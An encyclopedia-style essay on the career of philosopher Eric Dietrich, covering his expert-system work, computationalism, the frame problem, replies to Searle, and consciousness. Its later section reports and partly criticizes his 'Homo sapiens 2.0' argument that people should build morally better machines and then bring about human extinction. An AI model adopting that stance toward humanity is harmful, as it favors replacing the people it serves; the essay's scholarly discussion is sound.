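# Eric Dietrich: his career and work in the philosophy of mind and artificial intelligence

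## Training and early work in artificial intelligence, 1972–1988

Eric Dietrich is an American philosopher of mind who worked as an artificial intelligence engineer before joining Binghamton University, in New York State, in 1988. He is the founding editor of the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* (JETAI). He has defended the idea that minds are computers, and he thinks people should build machines morally better than themselves and then let humanity end. He also wrote a widely downloaded paper denying that philosophy makes progress.

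Dietrich trained first in mathematics. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists an associate degree from Casper College in Wyoming, where he studied from 1972 to 1974, and a bachelor's degree with high honours from the University of Wyoming in 1976. He then studied philosophy at the University of Arizona, where he took a master's degree in 1978, and spent 1980–81 as a graduate fellow in computer science at Indiana University. In 1981 he became an engineer in the artificial intelligence unit of Martin Marietta Aerospace (now part of Lockheed Martin) in Denver. His doctoral study at Arizona, from 1983 to 1985, overlapped with that job and the next one.

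### PATHFINDER and the space-station program

In his first listed paper from the Denver years, published in *Pathfinder*, Dietrich and Robert Cummins, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, asked how two agents with no common language could come to share a symbol (Cummins and Dietrich 1982). Suppose a speaker wants a listener to believe that a coconut is about to fall on the listener's head. Without words, the speaker puts on a performance. The listener works out what the speaker is trying to convey, trusts the speaker, and so believes it. Paul Grice had described this mechanism in his work on meaning. David Lewis's account of convention explains why the two would use the performance again. It worked once, and each knows that it worked and that the other knows this, so both have a reason to treat it the same way next time. After a few repetitions, any arbitrary sign will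 do. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett had joined these two accounts in 1973, and Cummins and Dietrich wanted to see whether software could go through the steps.

PATHFINDER consists of two programs. LEADER goes through a maze and marks the paths, and FOLLOWER has to find LEADER by discovering what the marks mean. It may learn, for instance, that "Y" means "avoid this path". Beliefs and intentions are hidden, so it is hard for two parties to tell whether they have understood each other. The maze provides a test, because they have understood each other if FOLLOWER reaches LEADER.

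In the version that Cummins and Dietrich had running, every fork in the maze had two branches, each branch carried at most one mark, and only the marks at the first fork counted. They hoped to add names and general terms, and then to develop a complete first-order language using the logician Alfred Tarski's method of building up the truth conditions of sentences from their parts. This goal was far beyond the running version, which used only one symbol, and the paper contains no results from trials.

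The other Denver project was an expert system, a program that does the work of a human specialist in one narrow field. The builders of such a program interview the specialist at length and encode what they hear as if-then rules, most of them rules of thumb, or heuristics. Unlike an algorithm, which guarantees a result, a heuristic usually gives a good enough one but sometimes fails, which is acceptable when no fast algorithm exists. The program searches for a rule that fits the present situation, applies it, and repeats the process on the changed situation until it has solved the problem or run out of rules.

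Dietrich and his Martin Marietta colleague Matthew Imamura presented EMES, the "energy management expert system", at an engineering conference in 1983. It was part of a NASA contract to automate the solar power supply of a future space station. *Power Subsystem Automation Study* (Imamura, Moser and Veatch 1983), the report on the contract's first phase, credits Dietrich with the work on artificial intelligence and expert systems. Imamura, Moser and Veatch concluded that such programs might manage electrical consumables and batteries on board, and might help ground staff with fault diagnosis and mission planning.

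In a second report, also titled *Power Subsystem Automation Study*, Tietz, Lewy and colleagues (1984) described the prototype, EMES, as the first expert system for spacecraft energy management. A user enters the station's orbit and its electrical loads, meaning the instruments and housekeeping equipment that draw power. EMES then searches the mission schedule for times when the loads need more power than the solar arrays or batteries can supply, and revises the schedule, printing the reasons as it works. One rule removes an interruptible load from the schedule if it would run during a shortage. If no interruptible loads remain, other rules reduce the station's baseline consumption.

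EMES used 77 heuristics, coded in about 150 rules, to do this, and it was slow. On a VAX-11/750 minicomputer, it needed about three hours to set up for a seven-orbit schedule and then an hour for each orbit, while a human expert needed minutes. Tietz and colleagues blamed the hardware and their own overuse of rules, and thought both problems could be fixed. Dietrich is not among the report's authors and changed jobs that year, so it is hard to say how much of the final rule set was his.

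Their more lasting complaint was about expert systems in general. They wrote that it is easier to build a program that outperforms most specialists in a narrow domain than one that can do what a three-year-old does, and that an expert system performs badly near the edge of its competence without any sign that something is wrong. Much of Dietrich's research over the next decade was about this gap between narrow expertise and ordinary abilities, though EMES may not have been what led him to it.

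From 1984 to 1986 Dietrich was technical director and a founding member of the Applied Artificial Intelligence Lab at Breit International in Boulder, Colorado. He helped organise the first Rocky Mountain Conference on Artificial Intelligence in June 1986, and Breit published the proceedings. After a summer at Colorado State University he moved to the Computing Research Laboratory at New Mexico State University, where he stayed until 1988 and also taught computer science. The papers he lists from New Mexico cover programs that reason by generating models of a situation, artificial intelligence for large electricity networks, and "multi-domain problem solving", in contrast to expert systems, which usually work in a single domain.

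### The dissertation and its vocabulary

Dietrich received his doctorate in December 1985. His subject was propositional attitudes, which are states in which someone takes an attitude to a proposition, such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to stop. In *Computer Thought: Propositional Attitudes and Meta-Knowledge* (1985), Dietrich criticized both fields he had trained in. He argued that artificial intelligence researchers freely described their programs as having beliefs and desires but ignored existing theories of both, so their explanations were often little better than everyday talk. Philosophers and psychologists had theories and liked to state them in computational terms, but in his view they misunderstood what computation is.

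Dietrich argued that the philosophers' and psychologists' own theories entail that propositional attitudes are a kind of abstract data type. Programmers define an abstract data type by what one can do with it and leave open how the machine stores it. A queue, for example, is anything that lets a program add items at the back and remove them from the front, however they are stored in memory. On this model, a belief is presumably whatever a system can form, reason from and revise in the right ways, whether it is stored in silicon or neurons. Dietrich also drew consequences for consciousness in computers and for "meta-processing", a system's processing of its own states.

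A few terms from this debate recur throughout his later work. Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a thought about Paris is about Paris; it has no special connection with intending to do things. A mental representation is an internal state that stands for something and that a thinking system uses to guide what it does, as a delivery robot might use a stored floor plan. Computationalism is the view that thinking is a kind of computation, so that explaining a mind means finding the algorithms it runs. The terms are connected because, as Dietrich (1989) argued, a computationalist has to posit inner states and then interpret them by saying what they are about.

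Dietrich developed a defence of computationalism at Binghamton. In his 1990 paper "Computationalism", part of that defence, he noted that the view does not specify which functions the mind computes. It requires only that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could compute them. Theories of cognition that contradict each other can therefore all be computationalist.

### The frame problem

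The frame problem is the problem of how a reasoner picks out what is relevant, or what an action changes, without checking everything it knows. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed it in 1969 for robots that reason in formal logic. Dietrich and Fields (1995), in *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*, illustrated it with a robot that grips a toy block and carries it from one place to another. Suppose the robot initially believes that the block is on the table, its hand is empty, the walls are green, and it has five fingers. It needs to change only the first two beliefs, and if it stops to confirm the others, along with everything else it knows about the room, it will never get anything done.

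Writing a rule for each fact that each action leaves unchanged would take about 50,000 rules for just 50 actions and 1,000 facts. One could instead have the robot assume that nothing changes unless a rule specifies a change, but then somebody has to foresee every change, including that moving a block also moves any block resting on it. In *Cognitive Wheels*, Dennett described a robot that rescues its spare battery from a room with a time bomb by pulling out the wagon the battery sits on. The bomb is on the same wagon. The robot has every fact it needs but fails to connect two of them, and the connection matters because of a circumstance particular to this room.

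For McCarthy and Hayes, this was a difficulty for the designer, who has to find the right logical notation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* explains that many philosophers saw in it a wider question about how any thinker can decide on the basis of what is relevant without first considering everything that is not. Jerry Fodor, a leading philosopher of mind of the period, went furthest, and by 1987 he was equating the frame problem with the problem of how the cognitive mind works.

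### Wanton inference and the dispute with Fodor

Dietrich arrived at his answer while working with Chris Fields, who also wrote on the physics of measurement and was still publishing with him in the 2020s. They presented a paper on "creative problem solving using the wanton inference strategy" at the 1986 Boulder conference. Dietrich also gave talks on the idea that year, and in one he connected it with the frame problem. He and Fields developed it in a 1992 chapter, "The wanton module and the frame problem", and reused some of that text in the 1995 article. A book on the frame problem reprinted the article in 1996. By then they were calling the strategy "promiscuous".

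An expert system searches only where its rules direct it, which works until it meets a problem its builders did not foresee. A wanton reasoner compares the problem with almost anything it knows. Because a random search would hardly ever find anything useful, Dietrich and Fields proposed that it follow slight, superficial resemblances, such as similar spelling or sentence structure, in case one leads to something relevant. For example, if a system had a hypothesis about small particles circling a heavy centre, a few shared words might be enough to bring up what it knows about planets, which no list of "facts relevant to atoms" would have included. The strategy is meant to supplement the obvious guides to relevance, and is useful for novel problems, where those guides fail.

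The main target was the theory of mind in Fodor's 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. Fodor divided the mind into modules, which handle perception and language, and a central processor. Each module is like a special-purpose computer with a private database, and it cannot draw on the rest of what the person knows. In a visual illusion, for example, someone who has measured two lines and knows that they are equal may still see one as longer. The central processor is not restricted in this way. Fodor held that it forms beliefs in the way science confirms hypotheses. He thought such confirmation is "isotropic", meaning that evidence may come from anywhere in what we know; as he put it, "our botany constrains our astronomy". He also thought it is "Quineian", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, meaning that the support for one belief depends on the state of all the others.

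Fodor was right that people find relevant facts in unlikely places, and that nobody had a theory of how a computation could be sensitive to everything a person believes. He expected no such theory until science was nearly finished. He also thought that researchers had the architecture of the mind backwards. They had built scripts, heuristics and expert systems, which he called "jumped-up habits", and missed the mind's creativity and its tendency to think by analogy. Dietrich had helped to build a system of this kind at Martin Marietta, but he and Fields agreed with Fodor about creativity and analogy.

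They rejected the idea of a central processor with access to all the evidence. They argued that one can rarely tell in advance what is relevant to what. Few people, for example, would have expected the structure of the solar system to bear on the structure of the atom. A system that must never miss relevant evidence therefore has to examine every fact, and no computer could finish that search. If the system prunes the search, it will sometimes discard something relevant. It is then walled off from part of the evidence and counts, by Fodor's definition, as a module.

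Keeping all beliefs in balance is no easier. Dietrich and Fields held that people generate even ordinary beliefs on demand rather than storing them. Readers presumably believe that there are no horses on the moon, though few have had the thought before. To check a new belief against all the others, the processor would first have to generate them all, which would take longer than a lifetime. They concluded that Fodor's central processor is not a computer of any kind, so one must give up either computationalism or Fodor's theory, and they gave up Fodor's theory. They added that the processor could not be a physical system either, because Fields had argued in 1989 that quantum theory allows a computational description of any measurable behaviour. This last step is the most ambitious and the easiest to doubt, but the other two do not depend on it.

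Dietrich and Fields replaced the central processor with two promiscuous mechanisms, one that searches for evidence and one that updates beliefs. Both miss things, but a mind built this way would confirm new hypotheses some of the time and keep its beliefs reasonably consistent, and an ordinary computer could run it. They thought human intelligence was nothing more than this, an evolved way of surviving that is continuous with the intelligence of cockroaches and "rational" to the extent that it works.

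The argument is weakest in its use of the word "arbitrary". Fodor asked only that the central processor consider a non-arbitrary sample of the relevant evidence. Dietrich and Fields treated a sample as arbitrary if it might omit anything relevant, though they granted in a note that heuristics are not capricious. By their standard, working science, which was Fodor's model, is not isotropic either, since no scientist checks every fact before accepting a hypothesis. A defender of Fodor can make a weaker claim, that any belief might turn out to matter to any other and that thought can sometimes make the connection. A computer could satisfy that claim, which would give Dietrich and Fields what they wanted, but it would not explain why people make the right connection as often as they do, which was Fodor's puzzle.

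Wanton inference does little to solve the frame problem. Superficial resemblance can supply candidates, but something must then judge whether each one bears on the problem at hand, which is the frame problem again with a shorter list. Dietrich and Fields offered no program or success rate in 1995, and called their proposal "inchoate". The negative half of their argument has held up better. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work, a paper they published in 2020 proves that the open-ended form of the frame problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can get every case right.

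## Binghamton, the journal and the defence of computational minds, 1988–2003

Dietrich joined Binghamton's philosophy department as an assistant professor in 1988 and received tenure in 1994. He did much of his teaching for the graduate Program in Philosophy, Computers, and Cognitive Science (PACCS), which required courses in neural networks, computational theories of mind and programming. According to his vita, a $72,000 grant awarded in 1990 paid for an artificial intelligence laboratory, and he looked after the programme's network of workstations himself for most of the decade. He became director of graduate studies for PACCS in 1997. In 1999 he won both Binghamton's award for excellence in teaching and the equivalent award from the chancellor of the State University of New York.

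Some of his doctoral students took up problems he had met in industry. Rose Paradis wrote on the "brittleness problem", the tendency of expert systems to fail abruptly outside their narrow field. Clayton Morrison, who defended his thesis in 1998, worked on how a system could develop its own structured representations without a programmer writing them by hand. Bram van Heuveln finished in 2000 with a thesis called *Emergent Cognition*. He later joined the cognitive science department at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and co-wrote *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* (Dietrich, Fields and colleagues 2024).

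### The journal and its editorials

Dietrich dates his editorship of JETAI from 1988, and Taylor and Francis published the first volume in 1989. The journal is for research that treats artificial intelligence as a science. Its papers are supposed to add to what people know about intelligence, through theory or experiment, whereas in an engineering journal a program that is faster than its rivals is a result in itself. The journal was also open to philosophers. The first volume included an article on John Searle by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. A year later Michael Dyer, in *Intentionality and Computationalism*, defended computationalism against both Searle and Harnad. Harnad (1990) replied in *Lost in the hermeneutic hall of mirrors* that Dyer was reading meanings into a machine as a fortune-teller reads them into tea leaves.

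As editor of JETAI, Dietrich wrote eleven editorials from 1994 to 2002, according to his vita, and argued for a position in most of them. "AI and the mechanistic forces of darkness" (1995) begins as a mock horror story, in which soulless cognitive scientists toil under the Superstition Mountains of Arizona to turn humanity into numbers on magnetic tape. The story makes fun of people who find computationalism repugnant. "Dynamic Systems and Paradise Regained" (1999), subtitled "How to avoid being a calculator", discusses the dynamical systems approach, the view that cognition is best described by equations of continuous change, with little or no role for representations. Dietrich presented it as the latest of many attempts to overthrow computationalism. In 2002, in "Subvert the Dominant Paradigm!", DeJohn and Dietrich argued against three contributors to a new collection of essays on computationalism.

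Dietrich developed the 1995 theme most fully in an essay, *Cognitive Science and the Mechanistic Forces of Darkness* (2000), where he proposed that three things reinforce one another. AI researchers spend too much of their time on logic, because it is the part of thinking they know how to handle. (Half the papers JETAI received, he wrote, reported a theorem in logic.) The public knows that computers contain logic gates and concludes that a computer can only be a logic machine. And people do not want to be part of the natural order, which is also why many of them resisted Darwin. Since human life obviously involves more than logic, they infer that the mind is not a computer.

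Dietrich replied that a computer is a stack of "virtual machines". A word processor runs on an operating system, which runs on hardware, and each level needs its own kind of explanation, so programmers do not fix a bug in a word processor by rewiring the hardware. In the same way, he thought, the mind is nothing over and above the brain, but an account of neurons would not explain how it thinks. He admitted that cognitive science had failed at several things, including building an intelligent machine, but he did not think this refuted the theory, just as the theory of lift would still have been true if the Wright brothers had never flown.

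The point about levels is good. His diagnosis of his opponents' motives is less convincing, because it rests on a few quotations, and a person who dislikes a hypothesis may still have a sound argument against it. He was also unfair to Terence Horgan and John Tienson, whom he accused of merely asserting that human cognition is too rich for programs. They argued for this in their 1996 book from the features of belief that Fodor had stressed, which Dietrich and Fields had also taken seriously and written about for years.

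### What a computational explanation is

The positive case is in an earlier paper. Dietrich (1990), in *Computationalism*, began with what it takes to explain an ability as computation. Theorists first describe the ability as a function *F* from inputs to outputs. They then break *F* into simpler functions that they already understand, so that

*F* = *g*ₙ ∘ *g*ₙ₋₁ ∘ … ∘ *g*₁,

which means that applying *g*₁ to the input, *g*₂ to the result, and so on, gives the output of *F*. Finally, they interpret the system's physical states, so that each intermediate state stands for the output of one step and the input of the next.

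Dietrich had one more requirement, which he called productivity. Suppose two devices both give the product of any two numbers within their range, but one works out 4 × 7 by adding four sevens and the other finds 28 in a stored table. Dietrich held that only the adding device multiplies. The other device is also a computer, but it computes table look-up, and somebody had to know the products already to build it. So a computational theory of a person has to get the person's procedure right as well as match their answers.

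Dietrich thought critics of computationalism usually attacked one of two narrower views. "Computerism" is the view that the mind works like a present-day computer, carrying out one simple instruction at a time. He agreed that this is false, since the brain is nothing like such a machine. "Cognitivism" is the view that thinking consists of rational inferences between sentence-like propositions. He expected cognitive science to abandon it, partly because he doubted that a sudden "a-ha" insight is an inference at all. If thinking turned out to consist of operations on vectors, for example, cognitivism would be false but computationalism could still be true.

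The paper's most surprising claim is that humans and computers both have intentionality and that neither makes decisions. Dietrich argued that people are wrong to believe that only humans have intentionality and that both humans and computers make decisions. The claim about intentionality follows from the interpretation step, which gives any system with a good computational explanation, even a thermostat, states that are about something.

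His example of a decision was choosing between working on the paper and watching football. On the ordinary view, he weighs his duties against his desire for fun, sees which is greater, and then wills himself to act. On the computational view, he runs a conditional: if the duties outweigh the fun, work, and otherwise watch football. The result of the comparison automatically determines the next step, which leaves nothing for a will to do. He also explained why some choices are agonising. If each goal can change the comparison, the football goal lowers the weight of duty and restarts the procedure whenever duty is ahead, and the work goal raises it again whenever duty is behind. After perhaps a million rounds, a repair routine interrupts and, if all else fails, tosses a coin. To the person, this would feel like a struggle of the will.

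This is a plausible sketch of how a system could manage without a will, but it does not show that nobody decides anything. Dietrich defined a decision as including an extra act of willing. Compatibilists, who think free choice is possible in a deterministic world, could accept every step and say that deciding consists in running such a procedure. Dietrich dismissed objections based on free will in a note, saying that the aim was to explain cognition and not to save "some cherished notion of human agency".

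### Searle's Chinese room and the replies

If computers have intentionality, something must be wrong with the best-known argument that they lack it. Searle, an American philosopher, imagined himself in a room with a set of rules for responding to Chinese characters that people slip under the door. He knows no Chinese and recognises the characters only by their shapes, but by following the rules he sends out answers that convince the people outside that he speaks Chinese. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, without understanding any of the Chinese.

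Searle later argued in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that a program cannot by itself constitute a mind, because programs are purely formal, or syntactic, and minds have content of their own. This does not rule out all thinking machines, and Searle regarded the brain as one. He also thought that giving the program a body would not help. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that he pictured the room inside a robot, with some of the symbols coming from a camera and others moving the limbs. The man inside would still have only symbols and rules.

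Dietrich's main reply was to deny that programs are purely formal. His example was (+ x 1), an expression in the programming language Lisp that adds 1 to whatever x stands for. To evaluate it, the Lisp system has to find the value of x, which might be the expression 6. Its next step depends on x standing for 6, so x means something to the machine as well as to the programmer. He admitted that it means different things to each, since the programmer takes x to stand for the number six, while for the machine it stands only for another expression.

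He also doubted that "understanding one's own symbols" was a clear idea. If understanding a symbol takes further symbols, a system would have to understand those too, and so on without end, and this would be as true of humans as of computers. Searle himself described the room as behaving exactly like a Chinese speaker, so whatever it lacks makes no difference to its behaviour. Dietrich suspected that people who denied intentionality to computers were really thinking of consciousness, intelligence or a sense of self. He agreed that the computers of 1990 had no consciousness, and compared being one to being "an intelligent rock".

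The journal *Social Epistemology* published the paper with responses from thirteen commentators, including Harnad and the philosopher Paul Churchland (*Responses to Computationalism*, Balogh, Beakley and colleagues 1990). In *Against Computational Hermeneutics*, Harnad (1990) replaced the expressions in the Lisp passage with meaningless squiggles. The passage then described a machine that looks up one squiggle and finds another, which is what Searle had said computers do. Harnad added that a simulated furnace gives off no heat, and asked why simulated thinking should be any more real. Harnad seems to be right about the Lisp example. Searle wanted to know how symbols come to be about things in the world, and Dietrich had shown only that one symbol can stand for another.

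In *The Ubiquity of Computation*, a reply first published in 1993, Dietrich (2001) made the much bolder claim that every physical process is a computation. He relied on Fields's argument about measurement, which the two also used against Fodor. Since no measurement can be infinitely precise, a system's describable states are at most countable, meaning that they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Dietrich concluded that some program must completely describe how the system behaves, and that thinking, since it is a process, is computation too. He compared this with the claim that everything is made of atoms, which is not empty just because it is general. His claim could also turn out to be false. If people could solve the halting problem, which requires determining whether any given program will ever stop, then thinking would not be computation, because no computer can do that in every case.

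The argument needs a further premise about the rules by which a system changes state, because a system with countably many states may still move between them according to a rule that no program can compute. In *Harnad responds*, Harnad objected instead that computationalism was supposed to explain what distinguishes minds from planetary systems. Dietrich had once taken this concern seriously himself, writing in 1990 that it seemed wrong to say that a cyclist pumping up a tyre computes the ideal gas law, and that computationalism "cannot replace physics".

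He collected the debate in *Thinking Computers and Virtual Persons* (Dietrich, 1994), a book of thirteen chapters that included "Computationalism". According to the publisher's outline, one chapter compares intentionality to phlogiston, the substance early chemists believed burning things gave off. The comparison suggests that a mature science of the mind might drop intentionality altogether. Another chapter disputes "original" intentionality, the kind a mind is supposed to have without anyone interpreting it. The contributors did not all agree with the editor. One holds that only a neural network could be intelligent, and the last chapter argues that a framework in cognitive psychology is incompatible with brains being computers.

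### Markman and the dynamical systems approach

By the late 1990s the opposition came from within cognitive science, including from supporters of the dynamical systems approach. One of them, the philosopher Tim van Gelder, took as his example the governor that James Watt used to keep a steam engine at a steady speed. A computer could do this by repeatedly measuring the speed, comparing it with the target and calculating a correction. Watt's device instead has two weighted arms on a spindle that the engine turns. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and close the throttle, and as it slows they drop and open it. The arms and the engine affect each other continuously, and van Gelder saw no need to describe any of this as computing or representing. He thought the mind might be more like the governor than like the computer.

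Dietrich answered the critics with Arthur Markman, a psychologist who studies analogy and concepts. In "In defense of representation" (2000), they argued that the critics were really objecting to properties that particular theories had given representations, such as being long-lasting, abstract or built up from parts. They proposed a minimal notion, the "mediating state", which they thought all sides already accepted. It requires a system with changing internal states, a changing environment, information that flows both ways between the two, and internal processes that use those states to serve the system's goals. Researchers can then ask which further properties a given ability requires. Markman and Dietrich also wrote a survey that year of four rival approaches, including embodied cognition. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, they concluded that representation should remain a core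 part of cognitive science.

*Cognitive Dynamics* (2000), which they edited, extended the same reply with attempts to show that theories with representations could explain how thinking shifts with context and how concepts change. The critics thought representations were too rigid to explain either. Dietrich's own chapter was about how analogies change concepts.

The minimal definition is broad enough to include Watt's governor, since the angle of the arms carries information about the engine's speed and controls the throttle. The philosopher Anthony Chemero gave a good answer to this kind of argument in a 2000 paper. He granted that such systems contain representations by a reasonable definition, but argued that the equations already explain what the governor does, so calling the arm angle a representation may add nothing to the explanation. Markman and Dietrich's definition made it hard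 to deny that such systems have representations, but it also made the question less important. The three debated the matter in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2001.

In "Discrete Thoughts" (2003) they gave seven arguments for a stronger claim, that any system that has to tell two or more states apart needs discrete representations, meaning separate ones that do not shade into each other. An animal that flees from hawks and ignores pigeons, for example, may see shapes that vary continuously, but at some point it has to treat each shape as a hawk or a pigeon. They argued that higher thought must use discrete representations because it is full of such distinctions, and that if it does, computationalism is true. A dynamical theorist can reply that continuous systems also settle into one of several separate stable states, as a ball rolls into one of several hollows. If those states count as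 discrete representations, the theorist can accept most of the conclusion and still prefer to explain thought with differential equations.

The two sides later came closer together. In "Explanatory pluralism in cognitive science" (2009), Dietrich, Chemero and Rick Dale, another cognitive scientist, argued that no single framework was likely to explain all of cognition and that the debate between frameworks could not be resolved. They suggested studying how the theories could work together. This position differs greatly from that of the editorials, although "Discrete Thoughts" had already ended by calling for several kinds of representation.

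Dietrich had most to show for the representational approach in his work on analogy, which in 2000 he called one of the success stories of AI. The leading theory, from the psychologist Dedre Gentner, is that people store what they know as tree-like descriptions of how things are related, and that two concepts are analogous when one tree maps onto the other. The atom and the solar system match in this way, even though an electron does not resemble a planet. Researchers had built working programs on this principle. Dietrich wanted to know how the descriptions change while someone is finding an analogy, since a person may not have stored the two concepts in matching form. In a 2010 paper he described two such changes, one of them a rapid abstraction that he demonstrated with a computer model, and used them to link analogy with categorisation. Barker (2003), in *Mind games*, reported his view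 that nobody was close to building a machine that could spontaneously compare the atom to the solar system, as Ernest Rutherford did.

Binghamton closed PACCS, its cognitive science programme, in 2000. Dietrich had not expected the closure, and in his vita he gives it as the reason he switched his research from cognitive science to philosophy. He was a visiting professor at Virginia Tech in spring 2001 and became a full professor in Binghamton's philosophy department in 2003.

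## Consciousness and the case for replacing humanity, 2001–2011

Dietrich moved to philosophy more gradually than the closure of PACCS suggests. His vita lists a talk called "Materialism Can't Win, but It Can Draw" in Buffalo in 1996, and another there in 1999 on why "we will never understand consciousness". After 2000, consciousness became his main subject. He still published on representation with Markman, but in much of his new work he asked whether anyone could explain consciousness and whether humanity should build its own replacement. The questions are connected because the replacements he had in mind would have to be conscious.

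### Zombies and the steel pillars

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), the Australian philosopher David Chalmers used the idea of logical supervenience to argue against materialism, the view that everything is physical. One set of facts logically supervenes on another if any two logically possible worlds that match in the second set must also match in the first. For example, heat logically supervenes on the motion of molecules, because we cannot coherently imagine cold water whose molecules move exactly like those in a glass of hot water. Chalmers thought almost everything, including MTV (Dietrich's example), supervenes on physics in this way.

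Consciousness is the exception, because people can apparently imagine zombies, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Zombies* defines as creatures physically exactly like us but without experiences. If zombies are possible, the physical facts do not determine whether anyone is conscious. Materialism is then false and some kind of dualism is true, so consciousness is something beyond the physical.

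In *A Review of The Consciousness Mind* [sic] (1998), Dietrich agreed that zombies seem possible but doubted that this shows they are possible. He asked what things would be like if consciousness did supervene on the brain. If zombies would still seem just as possible, then their seeming possible is not evidence for either side.

He illustrated this with a story about villagers in a rain forest who have never seen long parallel lines. They find two enormous steel pillars rising into the sky. The pillars appear to meet in the clouds, so the villagers conclude that they do. Then one villager, after thinking hard about eyes and angles, realises that parallel pillars would look the same. The elders decide to suspend judgement.

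Dietrich thought everyone is in the villagers' position about consciousness. Suppose a brain process produces experience, and a scientist could watch it in her own head. She would see neurons firing, but seeing them would just be another experience. To see the process producing her consciousness, she would have to observe that consciousness from outside while also having it, which is impossible. So the connection would be hidden from her even if it existed. Dietrich preferred materialism because it is simpler, but he admitted that if his argument was right, nobody could ever know whether materialism is true. He and Anthony Gillies defended materialism against Chalmers again in *Consciousness and the limits of our imaginations* (2001).

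The story makes a fair point about trusting appearances, but it does not fully answer Chalmers's argument. Nobody observes heat supervening on molecular motion either; people deduce that it must from what "heat" means and what the molecules are doing. Chalmers argues that no similar deduction works for consciousness, and our inability to observe the connection does not explain why. The clever villager can also use geometry to predict how parallel pillars would look, whereas Dietrich had no comparable theory of why a physical process would seem non-physical to the creature it occurs in.

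### *Sisyphus's Boulder*

In 1998 Dietrich had called this result "very unsatisfying". A few years later he and the philosopher Valerie Hardcastle made it the thesis of their book *Sisyphus's Boulder* (2005). They argued that nobody will ever have a satisfying theory of consciousness, because consciousness has an essential property that prevents anyone from explaining it. They returned to Chalmers in an appendix, *Problems with zombies*. (Dietrich's vita dates the book to 2004 and the publisher to 2005.)

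The reasoning follows the 1998 review. According to Tony Milligan's 2006 review of the book, it concerns two intuitions: that zombies could exist, and that our experiences could be just as they are no matter what the world is like. A satisfying theory would have to remove both, as the theory of heat removes any temptation to imagine hot water whose molecules move like those of cold water. But we are already conscious whenever we observe consciousness, so no observation can remove these intuitions.

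This sounds like mysterianism, whose best-known defender, Colin McGinn, thinks human brains are not equipped to solve the problem. Dietrich and Hardcastle said they differed from the mysterians because they believed in a science of consciousness, as long as nobody expected it to explain what consciousness is. They thought scientists could classify experiences, match them with neural processes and make predictions, but philosophers should stop arguing about materialism and dualism. For Dietrich, this meant giving up the preference for materialism he had expressed in 1998.

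In *Sisyphus's Boulder*, Dietrich and Hardcastle also held that consciousness is the source of philosophy's other intractable problems. Milligan asked whether this is itself a metaphysical claim. If it is, they are doing what they tell other philosophers to stop doing. If it is not, they need to explain why this question has an answer when the others do not, and Milligan found no such explanation in the book. The objection seems right to me, and it seems to trouble the main thesis as well, since a claim about the essential property of consciousness is a claim about its nature. The weaker claim that nobody can currently imagine a satisfying explanation would not show that there will never be one.

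### Building *Homo sapiens* 2.0

Dietrich thought people could build a conscious machine even if nobody could explain consciousness. In May 2001 he gave a talk titled "Sure, but it won't help" at a workshop on the question "Can a machine be conscious?" Later that year he published a JETAI editorial, "Homo sapiens 2.0: Why we should build the better robots of our nature". *Homo sapiens* 2.0 is his name for machines that would replace humanity, keeping what is good in it but lacking its evolved vices.

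He worked on the idea for another ten years. In August 2006 he gave a keynote address on it, "After the Humans are Gone", at the North American Computers and Philosophy Conference, and the next year he published an article under that title in the magazine *Philosophy Now*. In the manuscript of *After the Humans are Gone*, he refers readers to the 2001 editorial for a longer discussion that includes sexism and racism.

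In his article *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), Dietrich argued that humans are a disaster for other species and for each other. He cited the biologist E. O. Wilson's estimate that half of all species will be extinct in a century if the destruction continues, and concluded that "humans are asteroids". He also suggested that once researchers know the algorithms of the human mind, they could build replacements for humanity, leaving out some of the parts that make people behave abominably and programming in our best moral theories.

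The last version, *Homo Sapiens 2.0* (2011), is a chapter in the collection *Machine Ethics*. By then Dietrich no longer relied on moral theories to make the machines good, and thought they would need sympathy.

Dietrich begins the chapter by arguing that people have a duty to become more moral. Children who enjoy pulling the wings off flies usually come to see that it is cruel, and whole societies have turned against slavery. In *Homo sapiens 2.0*, he calls the main step in this growth the Copernican turn. We learn that other people have hopes and pains like our own. Since we matter and they are like us, we conclude that they matter too, and stop treating ourselves as the centre of the universe. Most people complete the turn only partly, which is why they still do horrible things. Nobody should do horrible things, so everyone has a duty to improve. Humans have also improved at mathematics,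 but Dietrich says they had no duty to.

He then argues that evolution limits how moral people can become. He attributes child abuse, racism and rape to strong evolved preferences for one's own kin, for one's own group and for mating. He means common wrongdoing, not the acts of people like Hitler. He says humans also evolved to be moral, but he doubts that education or a better upbringing could make them much more so.

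Still, Dietrich thinks some things about humanity deserve to survive, including art, science and human-level intelligence. He accepts that these once justified our continued existence, but thinks they no longer do, now that machines might be able to carry them on.

Dietrich argued that such machines are possible because people are already machines, made of meat and partly moral. He expected computationalism to eventually lead researchers to the algorithms for intelligence. In his view, machines would have no evolutionary past to give them human vices, and if they also had sympathy, they would complete the Copernican turn at once. They would know that slavery is wrong as soon as they considered it. He concluded that because these machines would be better than people, people have a duty to build them and then bring about human extinction.

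### The evidence about child abuse and rape

Dietrich's evidence for the evolutionary limit is weaker than he suggests. He says that having a stepfather is the best predictor of whether a child will be abused or killed, and compares this with langur monkeys, whose males kill the infants of the male they have displaced. The statistic comes from the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson, who proposed that stepfathers on average feel less of the affection that restrains a parent, not that men have evolved to kill stepchildren as langurs kill infants. In 2000 the researchers Hans Temrin, Susanne Buchmayer and Magnus Enquist found no raised risk from step-parents in Swedish homicide records, though Daly and Wilson disputed their analysis.

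Dietrich's account of rape followed Randy Thornhill and Craig Palmer's *A Natural History of Rape* (2000), which treats it as either an evolved adaptation for mating or a by-product of such adaptations. He pointed out that most victims are of childbearing age and that rape occurs in every society and in many other species. The biologists Jerry Coyne and Andrew Berry, reviewing the book in *Nature*, cited a survey in which 29 per cent of American victims were under eleven, and so generally too young to conceive. The by-product theory is harder to refute, but mainly because it is such a weak claim, since even playing the piano is presumably a by-product of evolution.

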